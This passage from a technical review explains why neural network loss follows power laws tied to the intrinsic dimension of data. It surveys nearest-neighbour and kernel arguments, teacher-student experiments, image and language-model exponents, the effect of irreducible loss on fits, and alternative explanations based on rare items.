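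If the network is also an accurate piecewise-linear approximation to the target, its error is of order R² instead of R. The loss is then of order R⁴, or n^(-4/d). This case matters because ReLU networks compute piecewise-linear functions. Under this prediction, in ten dimensions, ten times the data would reduce the loss by 60%.

"Accurate" is a strong condition here, because a piecewise-linear function can pass through every training point and still have the wrong slope at all of them, in which case its error is of order R. The coefficients in the expansion also depend on the trained network, which changes as the sample grows. The prediction requires them to stay bounded as n increases, just as the theorem requires of K_f.

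The loss can also fall faster than predicted if the target has a simple structure. Sharma and Kaplan give the example of a target that is the sum of a function of three variables and a function of six others. The data have nine dimensions, but a network can learn the two functions in separate parts and add the results. The exponent for network size should then be 4/6 instead of 4/9, because the six-variable function is the slower one to learn.

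### When labels are noisy

With noisy labels, the middle term in the proof is no longer zero, and the error levels off at about the size of the noise, as it does when copying a single neighbour's label.

Noise also raises K_f. Neighbouring training points are about n^(-1/d) apart, and noise with standard deviation σ makes their labels differ by about σ. A function that fits both labels therefore needs a slope of about σ n^(1/d) between them. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) prove a general version for bounded data in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. If a function's average squared error on the training set is below the noise variance by ε, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order ε n^(1/d). This holds for networks of every kind and size. When K_f is multiplied by E[R], this growth cancels the n^(-1/d), so the theorem's limit does not shrink as n increases.

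The growth is slow in high dimension. With d = 10, ten times the data raises the required slope by only 26%. If n is small for the dimension, the training points may all be so far apart that a smooth function can fit any labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study this case for spheres, bell curves and similar distributions. They prove that fitting noisy labels with p parameters requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/p), ignoring logarithms. Keeping the constant bounded therefore takes about nd parameters, whereas n would be enough to fit the data. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with an assumed effective dimension between 15 and 150, they estimate that one to ten million parameters are needed, but they call this calculation highly speculative. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extends such laws from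 squared error to common classification losses.

Language modelling meets neither of the theorem's conditions on labels and fit. A passage can continue in many ways, so even someone who knows the true probabilities can't be certain of the next word. A model that gave probability 1 to every word of its training text would predict new text badly.

### Does the network stay smooth as data grow?

Without noise, a smooth fit always exists, because the target itself passes through all the training points with constant K_F. Bubeck and Sellke point out that their law therefore does not cover noise-free labels, and that a version that did would have to consider how networks learn as well as which functions they can represent. Whether training finds a smooth fit is still an open question.

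*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) gives a proof for one simple case, networks with a single input and one hidden layer of ReLUs that fit the data with the smallest possible weights. A very weak penalty on the weights would push training towards such a network. Hanin describes exactly the functions these networks compute. For instance, if the data curve upwards at one training point and downwards at the next, the function is a straight line between them. For Lipschitz targets, these networks are as accurate as any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. The proof therefore closes the gap in one dimension, where each interval between training points has just two ends, but it doesn't cover higher dimensions or other ways of training.

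The Lipschitz constant of a real network is difficult to measure because computing it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, calculate a lower limit, the largest gradient at any training point, and an upper limit, the product of the separate layers' constants. For an image classifier with 50 layers, the two limits differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower limit is much closer to the true value for realistic inputs. For a smaller classifier, they blended the training images that had the largest gradients, and the gradients at the blends were less than twice as large.

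They also trained a small ReLU network on subsets of MNIST1D, a set of artificial one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. The largest gradient grew roughly as n^0.37 and the average gradient as n^0.36. If K_f grows as n^0.37, the theorem's limit is of order n^(0.37 − 1/d), which rises with n in three or more dimensions.

This result doesn't show that the predictions get worse, or that K_f grows in the networks the theorem describes. In other experiments, Khromov and Singh found that K_f is largest when a network has barely enough parameters to fit its data, and falls as the network gets wider. They kept the width at 256 units while adding data, which moves a network towards that peak, whereas the theorem assumes far more parameters than training points. In classification, the label jumps at the boundary between two classes, so a network that locates the boundary more precisely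 must change its output over a shorter distance. K_f can therefore grow while the error rate falls.

The theorem also assumes more than its proof needs. A few places where f is steep hardly matter if its output usually changes little between a test point x and its nearest training point x₀. It would be enough to show that the average of |f(x) − f(x₀)| is of order n^(-1/d), but for deep networks in several dimensions this too remains an assumption.

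### Sharma and Kaplan's argument for parameters

Sharma and Kaplan started from a network with N parameters and unlimited data. In their simplest model, N equal cubes fill a d-dimensional unit cube, and the predictor is constant in each. The cubes have side N^(-1/d), so for a Lipschitz target the error is at most of that order and the squared error is of order N^(-2/d). If the predictor is instead linear in each cube and the target is smooth, the squared error is of order N^(-4/d).

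The conjecture is that a network does something similar on the set where the data lie. Its early layers would discard what is irrelevant to the task and map the inputs onto a manifold of dimension d, and its parameters would then divide this manifold into ever smaller regions. The journal version, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), describes networks as "effectively just performing regression on a data manifold". For ReLU networks the predicted exponent is 4/d, both for squared error and for the excess of cross-entropy over its minimum.

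A deep ReLU network can have far more linear pieces than parameters. If each piece counted as a separate region, the loss would fall faster than N^(-4/d). Sharma and Kaplan reply that training can't adjust the pieces independently, because the network has only N parameters, so they expect N to determine the resolution. This is plausible for a generic target, but they don't prove it.

The conjecture would also explain why power laws extend over such large ranges. In ten dimensions, making the regions ten times narrower takes ten billion times as many parameters, so if performance changes gradually with their width, it changes extremely gradually with N. The power law should end when the data run out or when the remaining loss is pure noise. It could also change if the manifold is thin in some directions, like the noisy plane in the previous section.

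Sharma and Kaplan began with parameters because they considered this the simplest case. With limited data, one also has to deal with overfitting. They noted that the exponents for data and parameters are often similar, and suggested that the data exponent might come from interpolation between training points. In their acknowledgements, they credit Yasaman Bahri with stressing that the theory could be adapted to data. In the paper that followed, Bahri, Sharma, Kaplan and colleagues replaced the side N^(-1/d) with the nearest-neighbour distance n^(-1/d). They then derived the parameter result from the data result by imagining a network that uses its N parameters to match the target at N randomly chosen points. By the same proof, the loss of this network is at most of order N^(-1/d).

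The gap about smoothness arises when the training data is finite. The training loss on n points doesn't depend on the network's output between them, so it doesn't penalise fluctuations there. With unlimited data, training penalises errors anywhere on the manifold, so a network gains nothing by fluctuating.

### Resolution-limited and variance-limited regimes

Both arguments apply to what Bahri and colleagues call the resolution-limited regime, in which the loss depends on how finely the scarcer resource, data or parameters, divides up the manifold. If that resource becomes plentiful instead, the loss approaches a limit set by the other one. This is the variance-limited regime, where the exponent does not depend on the manifold's dimension.

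Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship shows the difference. After a few thousand points, the fitted line is almost the best possible line. More data bring the training points closer together, but the line cannot bend to follow the curve. The remaining error is the constant error of the best line plus a small excess because the sample is finite.

This excess falls as 1/n. The training loss is an average over n examples, so it differs from its expected value by about 1/√n, and the fitted weights differ from their limiting values by a similar amount. These deviations are about equally likely in either direction, so on average their first-order effects largely cancel, leaving effects that depend on their squares, which are of order 1/n. Bahri and colleagues make this argument for training that uses the whole data set at every step. They expect it to hold for the usual method of training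 on small random batches, but do not prove it.

| What grows | Relative size | Regime | Behaviour of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Far fewer training points than parameters | Resolution-limited | Falls as n^(-α), with α set by the data |
| Data | Far more training points than parameters | Variance-limited | Approaches its limit as 1/n |
| Parameters | Far fewer parameters than training points | Resolution-limited | Falls as N^(-α), with α set by the data |
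| Parameters | Far more parameters than training points | Variance-limited | Approaches its limit as 1/width |

The width of a deep network is roughly proportional to √N, so the last row corresponds to N^(-1/2).

A network of fixed size moves from the first row to the second as its training set grows. Its loss follows n^(-α) at first and then levels off. Fitting a single power law to both parts without subtracting the final level gives an exponent that is too small, which may lead to an overestimate of the data's dimension. Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited regime closer to how people train real networks.

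### The kernel version

Kernel regression is a method simple enough for the loss to be calculated directly, without an assumption about K_f. It predicts with

f(x) = w₁ k(x, x₁) + ... + w_n k(x, x_n),

where the kernel k measures how similar two inputs are and the weights w_j make f match the training labels. The method is relevant to networks because an extremely wide network, trained in small steps, behaves like kernel regression with a kernel that stays fixed during training.

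A kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns that together can represent any target. If the data are uniform on a wrapped cube and the kernel depends only on the displacement between two inputs, these patterns are sine and cosine waves. Each has an eigenvalue, and kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn the waves with larger eigenvalues. We number the waves from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and assume that λ_i = i^(-(1+a)), where λ_i is the eigenvalue of wave i. Bahri and colleagues take the target to be a random mixture of the kernel's own features, so wave i's average contribution to the target's mean square is proportional to λ_i.

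With n exact labels there are n equations, enough to determine about n amplitudes. Kernel regression learns roughly the first n waves and misses the rest, so

loss ≈ Σ i^(-(1+a)) over i > n ≈ ∫ u^(-(1+a)) du from n to infinity = n^(-a)/a.

The cut-off at n is approximate because the missing waves also distort the amplitudes of the learned ones. Bahri and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials, and get the same exponent a.

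The dimension enters when one counts the waves. In d dimensions there are about q^d waves with frequency up to q, so wave i has a frequency of about i^(1/d). Differentiating a wave of frequency q t times multiplies it by q^t. For a kernel to have t derivatives, its eigenvalues must therefore shrink quickly enough to offset both this factor and the number of waves, which requires them to fall about as fast as q^(-(d+t)). Substituting q = i^(1/d) gives

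λ_i ≈ i^(-(d+t)/d) = i^(-(1+t/d)),

and hence a = t/d. Strictly, smoothness gives only an upper limit on the eigenvalues, so a is at least t/d, with equality if the kernel is no smoother than it has to be. In ten dimensions, t = 2 gives a loss of n^(-0.2) and t = 4 gives n^(-0.4), the same rates as the two expansions around the nearest training point.

These rates agree because points spaced n^(-1/d) apart cannot resolve waves much shorter than that spacing. They can resolve frequencies up to about n^(1/d), which covers about n waves. The first n waves therefore make up the part of the target that is coarser than the nearest-neighbour distance.

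Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, made this connection before either of the network papers. They describe kernel regression as local interpolation whose quality depends on the distance between neighbouring points. One of their examples is a random target whose values at two points a distance r apart have correlation e^(-r). The average squared difference between the two values is proportional to 1 − e^(-r), which is close to r at short distances. Copying the nearest label therefore gives a squared error proportional to E[R], which scales as n^(-1/d). Kernel regression with the matching kernel has the same exponent. They prove their general formula for points on a regular grid and conjecture it for random points.

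In the kernel version, the rate also depends on the target. If wave i contributes i^(-b) to the target's mean square, with b greater than 1, the same sum gives a loss of order n^(-(b−1)), and b can be large even in high dimension. The exponent a = t/d therefore follows from both the dimension and the assumption that the target is as rough as the kernel allows.

Noisy labels make the loss fall more slowly as the sample size n grows. *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) starts from a standard bound for kernel regression that balances the error from missing waves against the error from noise. If the loss would fall as n^(-A) without noise, the best balance gives n^(-A/(A+1)). For A = 2/d this is n^(-2/(d+2)), the rate for averaging over neighbours with noisy labels.

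A real data set may have only a finite number of such patterns. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) solve a version in which the eigenvalues follow a power law up to some number M and then stop. The loss follows a power law only while n and the number of parameters are both well below M, so a straight line on a log-log plot does not guarantee that the trend continues at larger sizes. M can be large even when d is small, because a low-dimensional surface can bend through many directions.

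### Why a fixed kernel is an imperfect model

A fixed kernel determines the order in which patterns are learned before it has any labels, whereas a network can change its features during training. If the target again depends on only two of its 100 inputs, a kernel that treats all 100 directions alike still has to cover waves in every direction, so n points reach frequencies of only about n^(1/100). For a million points this is 1.15, ignoring constants. A kernel that uses only the two relevant inputs reaches about n^(1/2), or 1,000. A network starts out like the first kernel, but if it learns to ignore the other 98 inputs, it behaves more like the second.

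Bahri and colleagues acknowledge this difference and report that, on real labels, fully trained networks have considerably larger exponents than models with fixed features. Maloney and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to models that learn representations. Brill (2024) raises the same objection to the whole manifold explanation, arguing that deep networks "do more than approximate functions".

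Bi and Calhoun try to include feature learning by letting the kernel change during training. If the kernel's eigenvalues start to fall more steeply, the exponent rises. But Bi and Calhoun assume limits on how the eigenvalues change instead of deriving those limits from the training process, so their result cannot predict the exponent of a particular network.

Sharma and Kaplan's theory allows for learned features, because their manifold depends on the task and possibly on the network's design as well as on the inputs. One therefore cannot calculate the d in their exponent from the raw data, although one could for a fixed kernel.

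## Do measured exponents match the prediction?

Measured exponents are close to the predicted 4/d on artificial tasks but match it only loosely on photographs. For language models, the agreement depends on which formula one uses and whether one subtracts the irreducible loss before fitting. Many of the tests vary the number of parameters N instead of the number of training points n, so they test the nearest-neighbour argument only indirectly.

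### Artificial targets with a known dimension

The cleanest test is a teacher-student experiment. A network with random, fixed weights (the teacher) labels the data, and another network (the student) learns to imitate it. The labels are exact, and the researcher sets d by choosing the number of input features.

Bahri and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from cubes with 2 to 9 dimensions. The teacher network had two hidden layers of 96 units, and the student networks had two of 192. The researchers trained the students for 40,000 steps on subsets of a fixed training set and averaged the logarithm of the test loss over eight random seeds. The fitted data exponents closely matched 4/d, which falls from 2 in two dimensions to 0.44 in nine. At those exponents, ten times the data cuts the loss by 99% in two dimensions and by 64% in nine.

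This is good evidence for the formula, because the predicted exponent varies by a factor of 4.5 and d was known. It also shows that the students did better than copying the nearest label, which would give an exponent of 2/d. The teacher has only about 10,000 weights, so a learner given its architecture could in principle recover it from a finite number of exact labels. The match with 4/d suggests that ordinary training did not exploit this at the sample sizes tested. But the inputs were uniform, the labels had no noise and d never exceeded nine, so the data were much simpler than text or photographs.

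Sharma and Kaplan had earlier run the corresponding experiment for N, with unlimited fresh data and teachers that used 2 to 19 inputs. They also measured the dimension separately, from 12,000 activation vectors of each trained student. For both squared error and cross-entropy, 4/α agreed closely with the measured dimension. It agreed less well with the number of inputs, because the loss fell somewhat faster than expected from that number. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the estimator underestimates the dimension near the edges of the cube, and that a random teacher may be too simple a function of its inputs. When they screened the teachers, the measured dimension came closer to the number of inputs.

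They also varied the power p to which the loss raises the error. If the local error is of order R², the exponent should be 2p/d. On a task with a measured dimension of about 7, the exponents followed this prediction, which is 0.57 at p = 2 and 1.14 at p = 4. Any mechanism that shrinks all errors by the same factor would also make the exponent proportional to p, so only the slope, 2/d, supports the geometric account in particular.

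The most informative of these experiments used targets made of separate parts. Sharma and Kaplan took a teacher with three inputs (measured dimension 2.98, 4/α = 3.3) and one with six (measured dimension 5.31, 4/α = 4.9). They then trained students on the sum of two three-input teachers, three three-input teachers, or a three-input and a six-input teacher, with separate inputs for each teacher. The measured dimension of the data was roughly the sum of the parts' dimensions, but 4/α matched the dimension of the largest part alone.

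With three three-input teachers, for example, the data have nine dimensions, but the exponent was close to 4/3 instead of 4/9. Halving the loss then takes about 1.7 times the parameters, compared with 4.8 times at 4/9. Sharma and Kaplan had predicted this exponent, which supports their theory. The result also means that nobody can infer the dimension of the data from an exponent without knowing how the target is built. Someone who saw only the loss curve would conclude that these data had three dimensions.

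### A one-dimensional counterexample

Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, chose a much simpler task, predicting x² from a single input x. For d = 1, Sharma and Kaplan's formula predicts that the squared error of a ReLU network falls as N^(-4). Liu and Tegmark trained a thousand networks at each width, with one hidden layer of 10 to 50 units, and took the median loss. N can stand for the number of units here because the number of weights is proportional to it.

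With ReLU-type units, the loss at first fell as N^(-4), but soon only as N^(-1). With SiLU units, a smoothed version of ReLUs, it fell as N^(-1) throughout. Going from 10 to 50 units reduces the loss 625-fold if the exponent is 4, but only fivefold if it is 1.

Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a minimum exponent, which a simple target can exceed. The measured exponent for x² fell below that minimum, even though x² is about as simple as a curved target can be. A single SiLU unit with extreme enough weights can approximate x² as closely as one likes, so limited capacity does not explain the shortfall, at least for SiLU networks. Training does not find those weights. A formula for how well N parameters can approximate a function therefore need not describe the network that training produces.

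Liu and Tegmark's own explanation is that a wide network contains many small groups of units, each of which has learned a rough version of the whole function. The network averages them, and averaging k independent errors of equal size divides the squared error by k. They tested this by comparing each network's losses with those expected from combining two networks half as wide. At 20 and 40 units the two distributions were similar. At two and four units the single network did better, so its units worked together in a way that averaging cannot reproduce. They have since added a note in which they call their theory questionable but stand by the measurements.

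Sharma and Kaplan's loss curves had also departed from the power law at large N. They fitted only the part that followed the power law and attributed the departure to a failure of optimisation, perhaps related to numerical precision. Such a fit could leave out a slower tail like the one Liu and Tegmark found.

The counterexample may matter less in high dimension. If the error from coarse resolution and the error that averaging removes simply add, the one that falls more slowly dominates in wide networks. For one hidden layer, the resolution error falls as N^(-4/d) and the averaging error as N^(-1), so the averaging error would dominate only when d is below 4. Kam and colleagues, who studied modular addition, cite the result as a direct contradiction of the geometric formula, and for N in one dimension it is. Liu and Tegmark did not vary n, so their experiment does not test Bahri and colleagues'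 data exponents.

### Photographs and medical scans

Nobody knows the true dimension of real image data, so the test compares an estimated exponent with an estimated dimension. Bahri and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on subsets of datasets such as CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. They compared 4/α with a dimension estimated from nearest-neighbour distances and describe the relationship as "less clear" than for teachers and students.

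Part of the trouble is that estimates of the dimension d vary widely. For CIFAR-10, the estimates quoted earlier were 13 to 26 from pixels and about 8 from a classifier's last hidden layer. The formula 4/d then predicts an exponent of 0.15 to 0.31 from the pixel estimates and about 0.5 from the hidden-layer estimate. A measured exponent that matches one of these predictions is therefore weak evidence for the formula.

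Sharma and Kaplan's comparison for N has the same weakness. Other researchers had found an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate on CIFAR-10, and 4/0.5 is 8. But the exponent and the dimension came from different networks in different studies, which Sharma and Kaplan say rules out a clean comparison. In their own experiments with small convolutional networks, 4/α agreed well with the measured dimension on CIFAR-10. But even the smallest networks did better on the training images than on new ones, so the limited data affected the results, and the test assumes unlimited data. On MNIST and two other collections, the loss did not follow a clear power law.

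Changing one property of the data at a time tests the prediction without measuring d. Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader categories. This changed the loss but not the data exponent. They also added random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10, which strongly affected the exponent. They conclude that the network learns the shape of the input data more or less independently of the classification task.

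Both results fit an explanation based on the inputs, but neither is decisive. In Sharma and Kaplan's version of the theory, the manifold contains only the features that the task needs. Sorting pictures into a few broad categories could have needed fewer features than sorting them into 100 classes, which would have raised the exponent. The noise experiment is ambiguous because pixel noise adds directions in which the data vary but can also make some pictures impossible to classify with certainty. That adds irreducible loss, which changes the slope of a log-log plot even if the dimension stays the same.

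On CIFAR-10, Bahri and colleagues found that the data exponent also depends on the network. It rose with width and then levelled off, while depth had a milder effect. A dimension calculated from a narrow network's exponent would therefore be too high. The exponent should level off if the prediction applies only to networks with far more parameters than training points.

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, compared collections instead of altering one. They used four collections of ordinary images and seven of medical scans, including brain MRI and chest X-rays. Six convolutional networks learned to separate two classes in each collection, from 500 to 1,750 training images. Their prediction comes from the theorem of Bahri and colleagues:

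log loss ≈ −(1/d) log n + log K + constant,

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the labels.

Among ordinary images and, separately, among medical scans, the loss rose with the measured dimension roughly as the formula predicts. But the medical scans had higher losses at similar dimensions, and their losses rose more steeply. Konz and Mazurowski attribute the difference to K, which they call label sharpness. They estimate it by sampling 1,000 images and finding the pair with the largest difference in label relative to the distance between them. Label sharpness was about 2.5 times as high for medical scans, which makes sense because a small tumour changes the label but little of the image.

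A larger K can explain why the medical losses were higher, but not why they rose more steeply on a logarithmic scale, because log K adds the same amount at every dimension in the formula. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that other factors could contribute.

The study also provides little evidence about how the loss depends on n, because its largest training sets are only 3.5 times as big as its smallest. For d = 20, the formula predicts that this increase lowers the loss by about 6%. By comparison, with 1,000 images, a collection with 30 dimensions should have a loss about 60% higher than one with 10. So the experiment mainly tests whether collections with a higher measured dimension are harder to learn, and these collections also differ in many other ways. The dog pictures of Pope and colleagues, where only the number of free inputs changed, are better evidence that higher-dimensional data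 are harder to learn.

### How irreducible loss changes the implied dimension

The predictions leave out the irreducible loss, which is substantial in language. Suppose the total loss is E + B n^(-α), where E is the irreducible loss. Differentiating its logarithm with respect to log n shows that the slope of the log-log plot is

−α × B n^(-α) / (E + B n^(-α)).

The fraction is the share of the loss that more data could still remove. If that share is one third, fitting a straight line to the total loss gives an exponent of only α/3, which triples the inferred dimension.

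A hypothetical model has an irreducible loss of 2.0 and a removable loss that is 2.0 at 100 million tokens and falls with a true exponent of 0.28. At 10 billion tokens the removable loss is 0.55, so the total has fallen from 4.0 to 2.55. On log-log axes, a straight line through these two totals has a slope of −0.098, and the formula d = 4/α then gives a dimension of 41. Subtracting the irreducible loss first gives 14. Between the two points the line stays within about 5% of the curve, so it does not look obviously wrong.

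Subtracting the wrong amount also causes errors. In this example, subtracting 1.8 instead of 2.0 would give an exponent of 0.23 and a dimension of 17, while subtracting 2.2 would give 0.36 and 11. Nobody can observe E directly, so researchers have to estimate it from the same loss curve as the exponent.

### Fitted exponents for language models

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a straight power law and found a data exponent of 0.095. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained the Chinchilla models and found a data exponent of 0.28, using a formula with an irreducible loss, a term for model size N and a term for sample size n. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, cite a later replication that fitted 0.37 to reconstructed Chinchilla results.

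Liu and Gore fix the exponent at 1/3 and fit only the other constants. They report good agreement with Chinchilla and with Farseer, a separately developed family of models, after excluding some Chinchilla runs that used very little training data. They derive 1/3 from how networks train, without using the dimension of the data.

Other experiments use smaller models and measure the slope of the total loss. For *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) trained models with 125 million parameters on three text collections. Cagnetta and colleagues used GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, which contains simple machine-written stories, and WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles. The table converts each data exponent into a dimension in the two usual ways.

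| Source of the fit | Irreducible loss subtracted? | Data exponent α | 2/α | 4/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | No | 0.095 | 21 | 42 |
| Havrilla and Liao, three collections | No | 0.10 to 0.15 | 13 to 20 | 27 to 40 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText | No | about 0.13 to 0.17 | 12 to 15 | 24 to 31 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | No | about 0.15 to 0.19 | 11 to 13 | 21 to 27 |
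| Chinchilla, original fit | Yes | 0.28 | 7 | 14 |
| Liu and Gore, Chinchilla and Farseer | Yes | 1/3, fixed in advance | 6 | 12 |
| Chinchilla, replication | Yes | 0.37 | 5 | 11 |

The implied dimension of text ranges from 5 to 42. Using 4/α instead of 2/α doubles the estimate, and leaving the irreducible loss out of the fit can triple it. The exponents of 0.095 and 0.28 would be compatible if about a third of the loss in the 2020 experiments was reducible. This is only a consistency check, because the two groups also used different text and trained their models differently.

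Measured exponents can differ even when studies train on the same text. On TinyStories, Havrilla and Liao found an exponent below 0.15, while Cagnetta and colleagues found 0.15 or more. The difference is small compared with the effect of subtracting the irreducible loss, but it changes 4/α by several dimensions.

### Comparing the exponents with measured dimensions

Havrilla and Liao ran the most direct test for language, because they measured the exponent and the dimension on the same text. They used TinyStories, web pages and database code, with training sets spanning three orders of magnitude. They estimated the dimension d from a trained model's last-layer vectors by maximum likelihood with 20 neighbours. Their theorem gives an exponent of 2/(d + 2) for a Lipschitz target on a d-dimensional manifold.

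The predicted exponents were within 0.02 of the measured ones, and most were too high. TinyStories had the lowest estimated dimension and the largest exponent, as the formula predicts. The results are encouraging, and they did not involve adjusting d to fit the measurements.

The test is less demanding than it looks, though, because all three measured exponents lie between 0.10 and 0.15. Guessing 0.125 every time would have been off by at most 0.025. The estimated dimension also depends on how it is measured. For one collection it rose from 15.6 to 20.0 when a larger model produced the vectors, and in another comparison it fell from 15.9 to 12.9 as the passages grew longer. As the dimension rises from 12.9 to 20.0, the predicted exponent falls from 0.13 to 0.09, almost as wide a range as that of the measured exponents.

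The larger problem is that Havrilla and Liao fitted the total loss, while their theorem describes an error that goes to zero. If subtracting the irreducible loss raised their exponents to the Chinchilla values of 0.28 to 0.37, the formula 2/(d + 2) would imply only 3 to 5 dimensions, far fewer than the measured 13 to 20. The theorem would still hold, because it only limits how slowly the error falls, but it would no longer predict the exponent.

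With 4/d, the Chinchilla exponents imply 11 to 14 dimensions, close to Havrilla and Liao's measurements. So a dimension of about 15 can be consistent with 2/(d + 2) if one leaves the irreducible loss in, or with 4/d if one subtracts it, as the theory requires. But the measured dimensions and the Chinchilla exponents come from different models and text, and 4/d assumes a smoother target than Havrilla and Liao's theorem does.

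Sharma and Kaplan's two-neighbour estimate for GPT-2, above 90, fits neither formula. Havrilla and Liao took 32 vectors from each document instead of one. The choice of method probably explains some of the gap between the estimates, since the maximum-likelihood method also gave Sharma and Kaplan lower values in the later layers. Until such estimates agree better, whether an exponent matches the dimension of language data depends heavily on whose estimate is used.

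### Exponents for model size

The best-known exponent for language models, 0.076, describes how the loss falls with the number of parameters N, so it does not belong in the table above. Sharma and Kaplan compared it with their dimension estimate. If α were equal to 4/d, this exponent would imply a dimension of about 53, but they measured 90 or more. The result agrees with their claim that α is at least 4/d, but with a dimension of 90, so would any exponent above 0.044. They noticed that the first attention layer had a dimension of roughly 50 to 80, which would have matched better, but did not use it because that layer does not contain everything the model needs for its prediction.

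The two kinds of exponent do allow one test that needs no dimension at all. In Havrilla and Liao's theory the model-size exponent is 2/d and the data exponent is 2/(d + 2). Eliminating d gives

data exponent = model-size exponent / (1 + model-size exponent),

so the data exponent should always be the smaller of the two. For the 2020 fits, 0.076 predicts a data exponent of 0.070, but the measured value was 0.095. For Chinchilla, 0.34 predicts 0.25 and the original fit gave 0.28. The relationship is thus roughly right for Chinchilla and has the wrong sign for the earlier models. Sharma and Kaplan had already remarked that published data exponents were slightly larger than model-size exponents in almost all cases, contrary to what classical statistics suggests.

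A single close match can also have more than one explanation. Liu and Tegmark extended their averaging argument to language models and obtained a model-size exponent of 1/3, almost equal to Chinchilla's 0.34. They say the match may be pure coincidence.

### Converting an exponent into a dimension is not a test

Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026), in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, present scaling exponents as consistent with the intrinsic dimension of data. As evidence, they take model-size exponents from published scaling curves and convert each exponent α into a dimension with the formula 2/α. For language, an exponent of 0.076 gives 26.3 dimensions and one of 0.35 gives 5.7. The exponent for video, 0.24, gives 8.3 dimensions, and the one for mathematics, 0.38, gives 5.3. They say this variation fits the manifold hypothesis because mathematics has more structure and fewer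 degrees of freedom than language.

Miñoza and colleagues did not measure any of these dimensions independently. Every positive exponent converts into a positive dimension, so none could have contradicted the theory. The two values for language differ by a factor of 4.6, which they attribute to insufficient training of the large models in the 2020 experiments. If they are right, the calculated dimension reflects the training procedure as well as the text. They do describe the numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates, and their derivation shows only that d is at least 2/α.

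Sharma and Kaplan pointed out in 2020 that the theory would be "tautological" for real data without a separate measurement of the dimension. Their experiments with sums of teacher networks show that converting between exponent and dimension can give results that are far off, even where the theory works.

An independent measurement is not enough if the formula has another adjustable constant. For a target with smoothness s and noisy labels, the standard data exponent is 2s/(2s + d). Given any measured exponent α below 1 and any measured dimension d, the smoothness

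s = αd / (2(1 − α))

makes them agree. At 15.6 dimensions, an exponent of 0.114 requires s = 1 and an exponent of 0.28 requires s = 3. Someone who is free to choose s afterwards can therefore accept both.

Fitting two exponents with the same smoothness s tests the prediction, because the value that fits one may not fit the other. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) comes close to this test for language models that use only some of their parameters on each token. It estimates d from the middle layers, then calculates s once from model scaling and once from data scaling. The two values are not exactly equal. The paper attributes this to the two experiments probing different parts of the error, and treats s as an effective parameter instead of a fixed property of the target. Its data experiments cover only 50,000 to 800,000 tokens, and over this sixteenfold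 range it is hard to tell a power law with an irreducible loss from one without.

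## What else could set the data exponent?

Several other mechanisms produce a power law in n without depending on the distance between examples. A larger data set contains rarer facts, makes it possible to detect links between words that are farther apart, and usually comes with more training steps. Each mechanism leads to its own formula for the data exponent α, and the formulas predict different changes in α when the data changes.

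### Rare items

Some facts are unrelated. Knowing the capital of Peru, for example, doesn't help anyone name the capital of Mongolia. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies the simplest possible learner for such data, which stores every labelled training item, answers correctly when an item recurs, and makes an error on every new one.

Suppose each draw produces item i with probability θ_i. The learner errs if the test item is i and all n training draws missed it, so

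average error = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n.

The covering proof of the n^(-1/d) rate uses the same sum, with cells in place of items. The number of cells is finite, which bounds the sum. Here there can be infinitely many items, and their frequencies determine the rate.

Let θ_i = C i^(-(1+a)) for some a > 0, which is a Zipf distribution. An item has probably appeared in the training set if n θ_i is above 1, and this holds for ranks up to about i* = (C n)^(1/(1+a)). The error is roughly the total probability of all the rarer items:

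Σ C i^(-(1+a)) over i > i* ≈ (C/a) × (i*)^(-a), which is proportional to n^(-a/(1+a)).

The data exponent is therefore a/(1 + a). When a = 1, the exponent is 1/2, so quadrupling the data halves the error. When a = 0.1, it is 1/11, so halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. Kernel regression with eigenvalues i^(-(1+a)) has a larger exponent, a, because n exact labels determine about n amplitudes, while n random draws cover only about the first n^(1/(1+a)) items.

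This derivation doesn't use distance. Setting the distance between any two different items to 1 would make the average nearest-neighbour distance equal the error, but it wouldn't help predict the exponent, because the items have no dimension to predict it from.

How the error falls with n depends strongly on the item frequencies. If m items are equally likely, the error falls as e^(-n/m), which is not a power law. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n. Exponents as small as those of language models require frequencies that follow a power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a similar contrast for data generated by a hierarchy of hidden rules. In the standard version of that model, the error stays high and then drops around one sample size.

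Noisy labels do not change Hutter's exponent. For squared loss, they add an error that more data cannot remove and a term of order 1/n, which shrinks faster than the term for rare items. The formula may also apply to people. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work independently arrived at the same exponent, a/(1 + a), with work situations in place of items.

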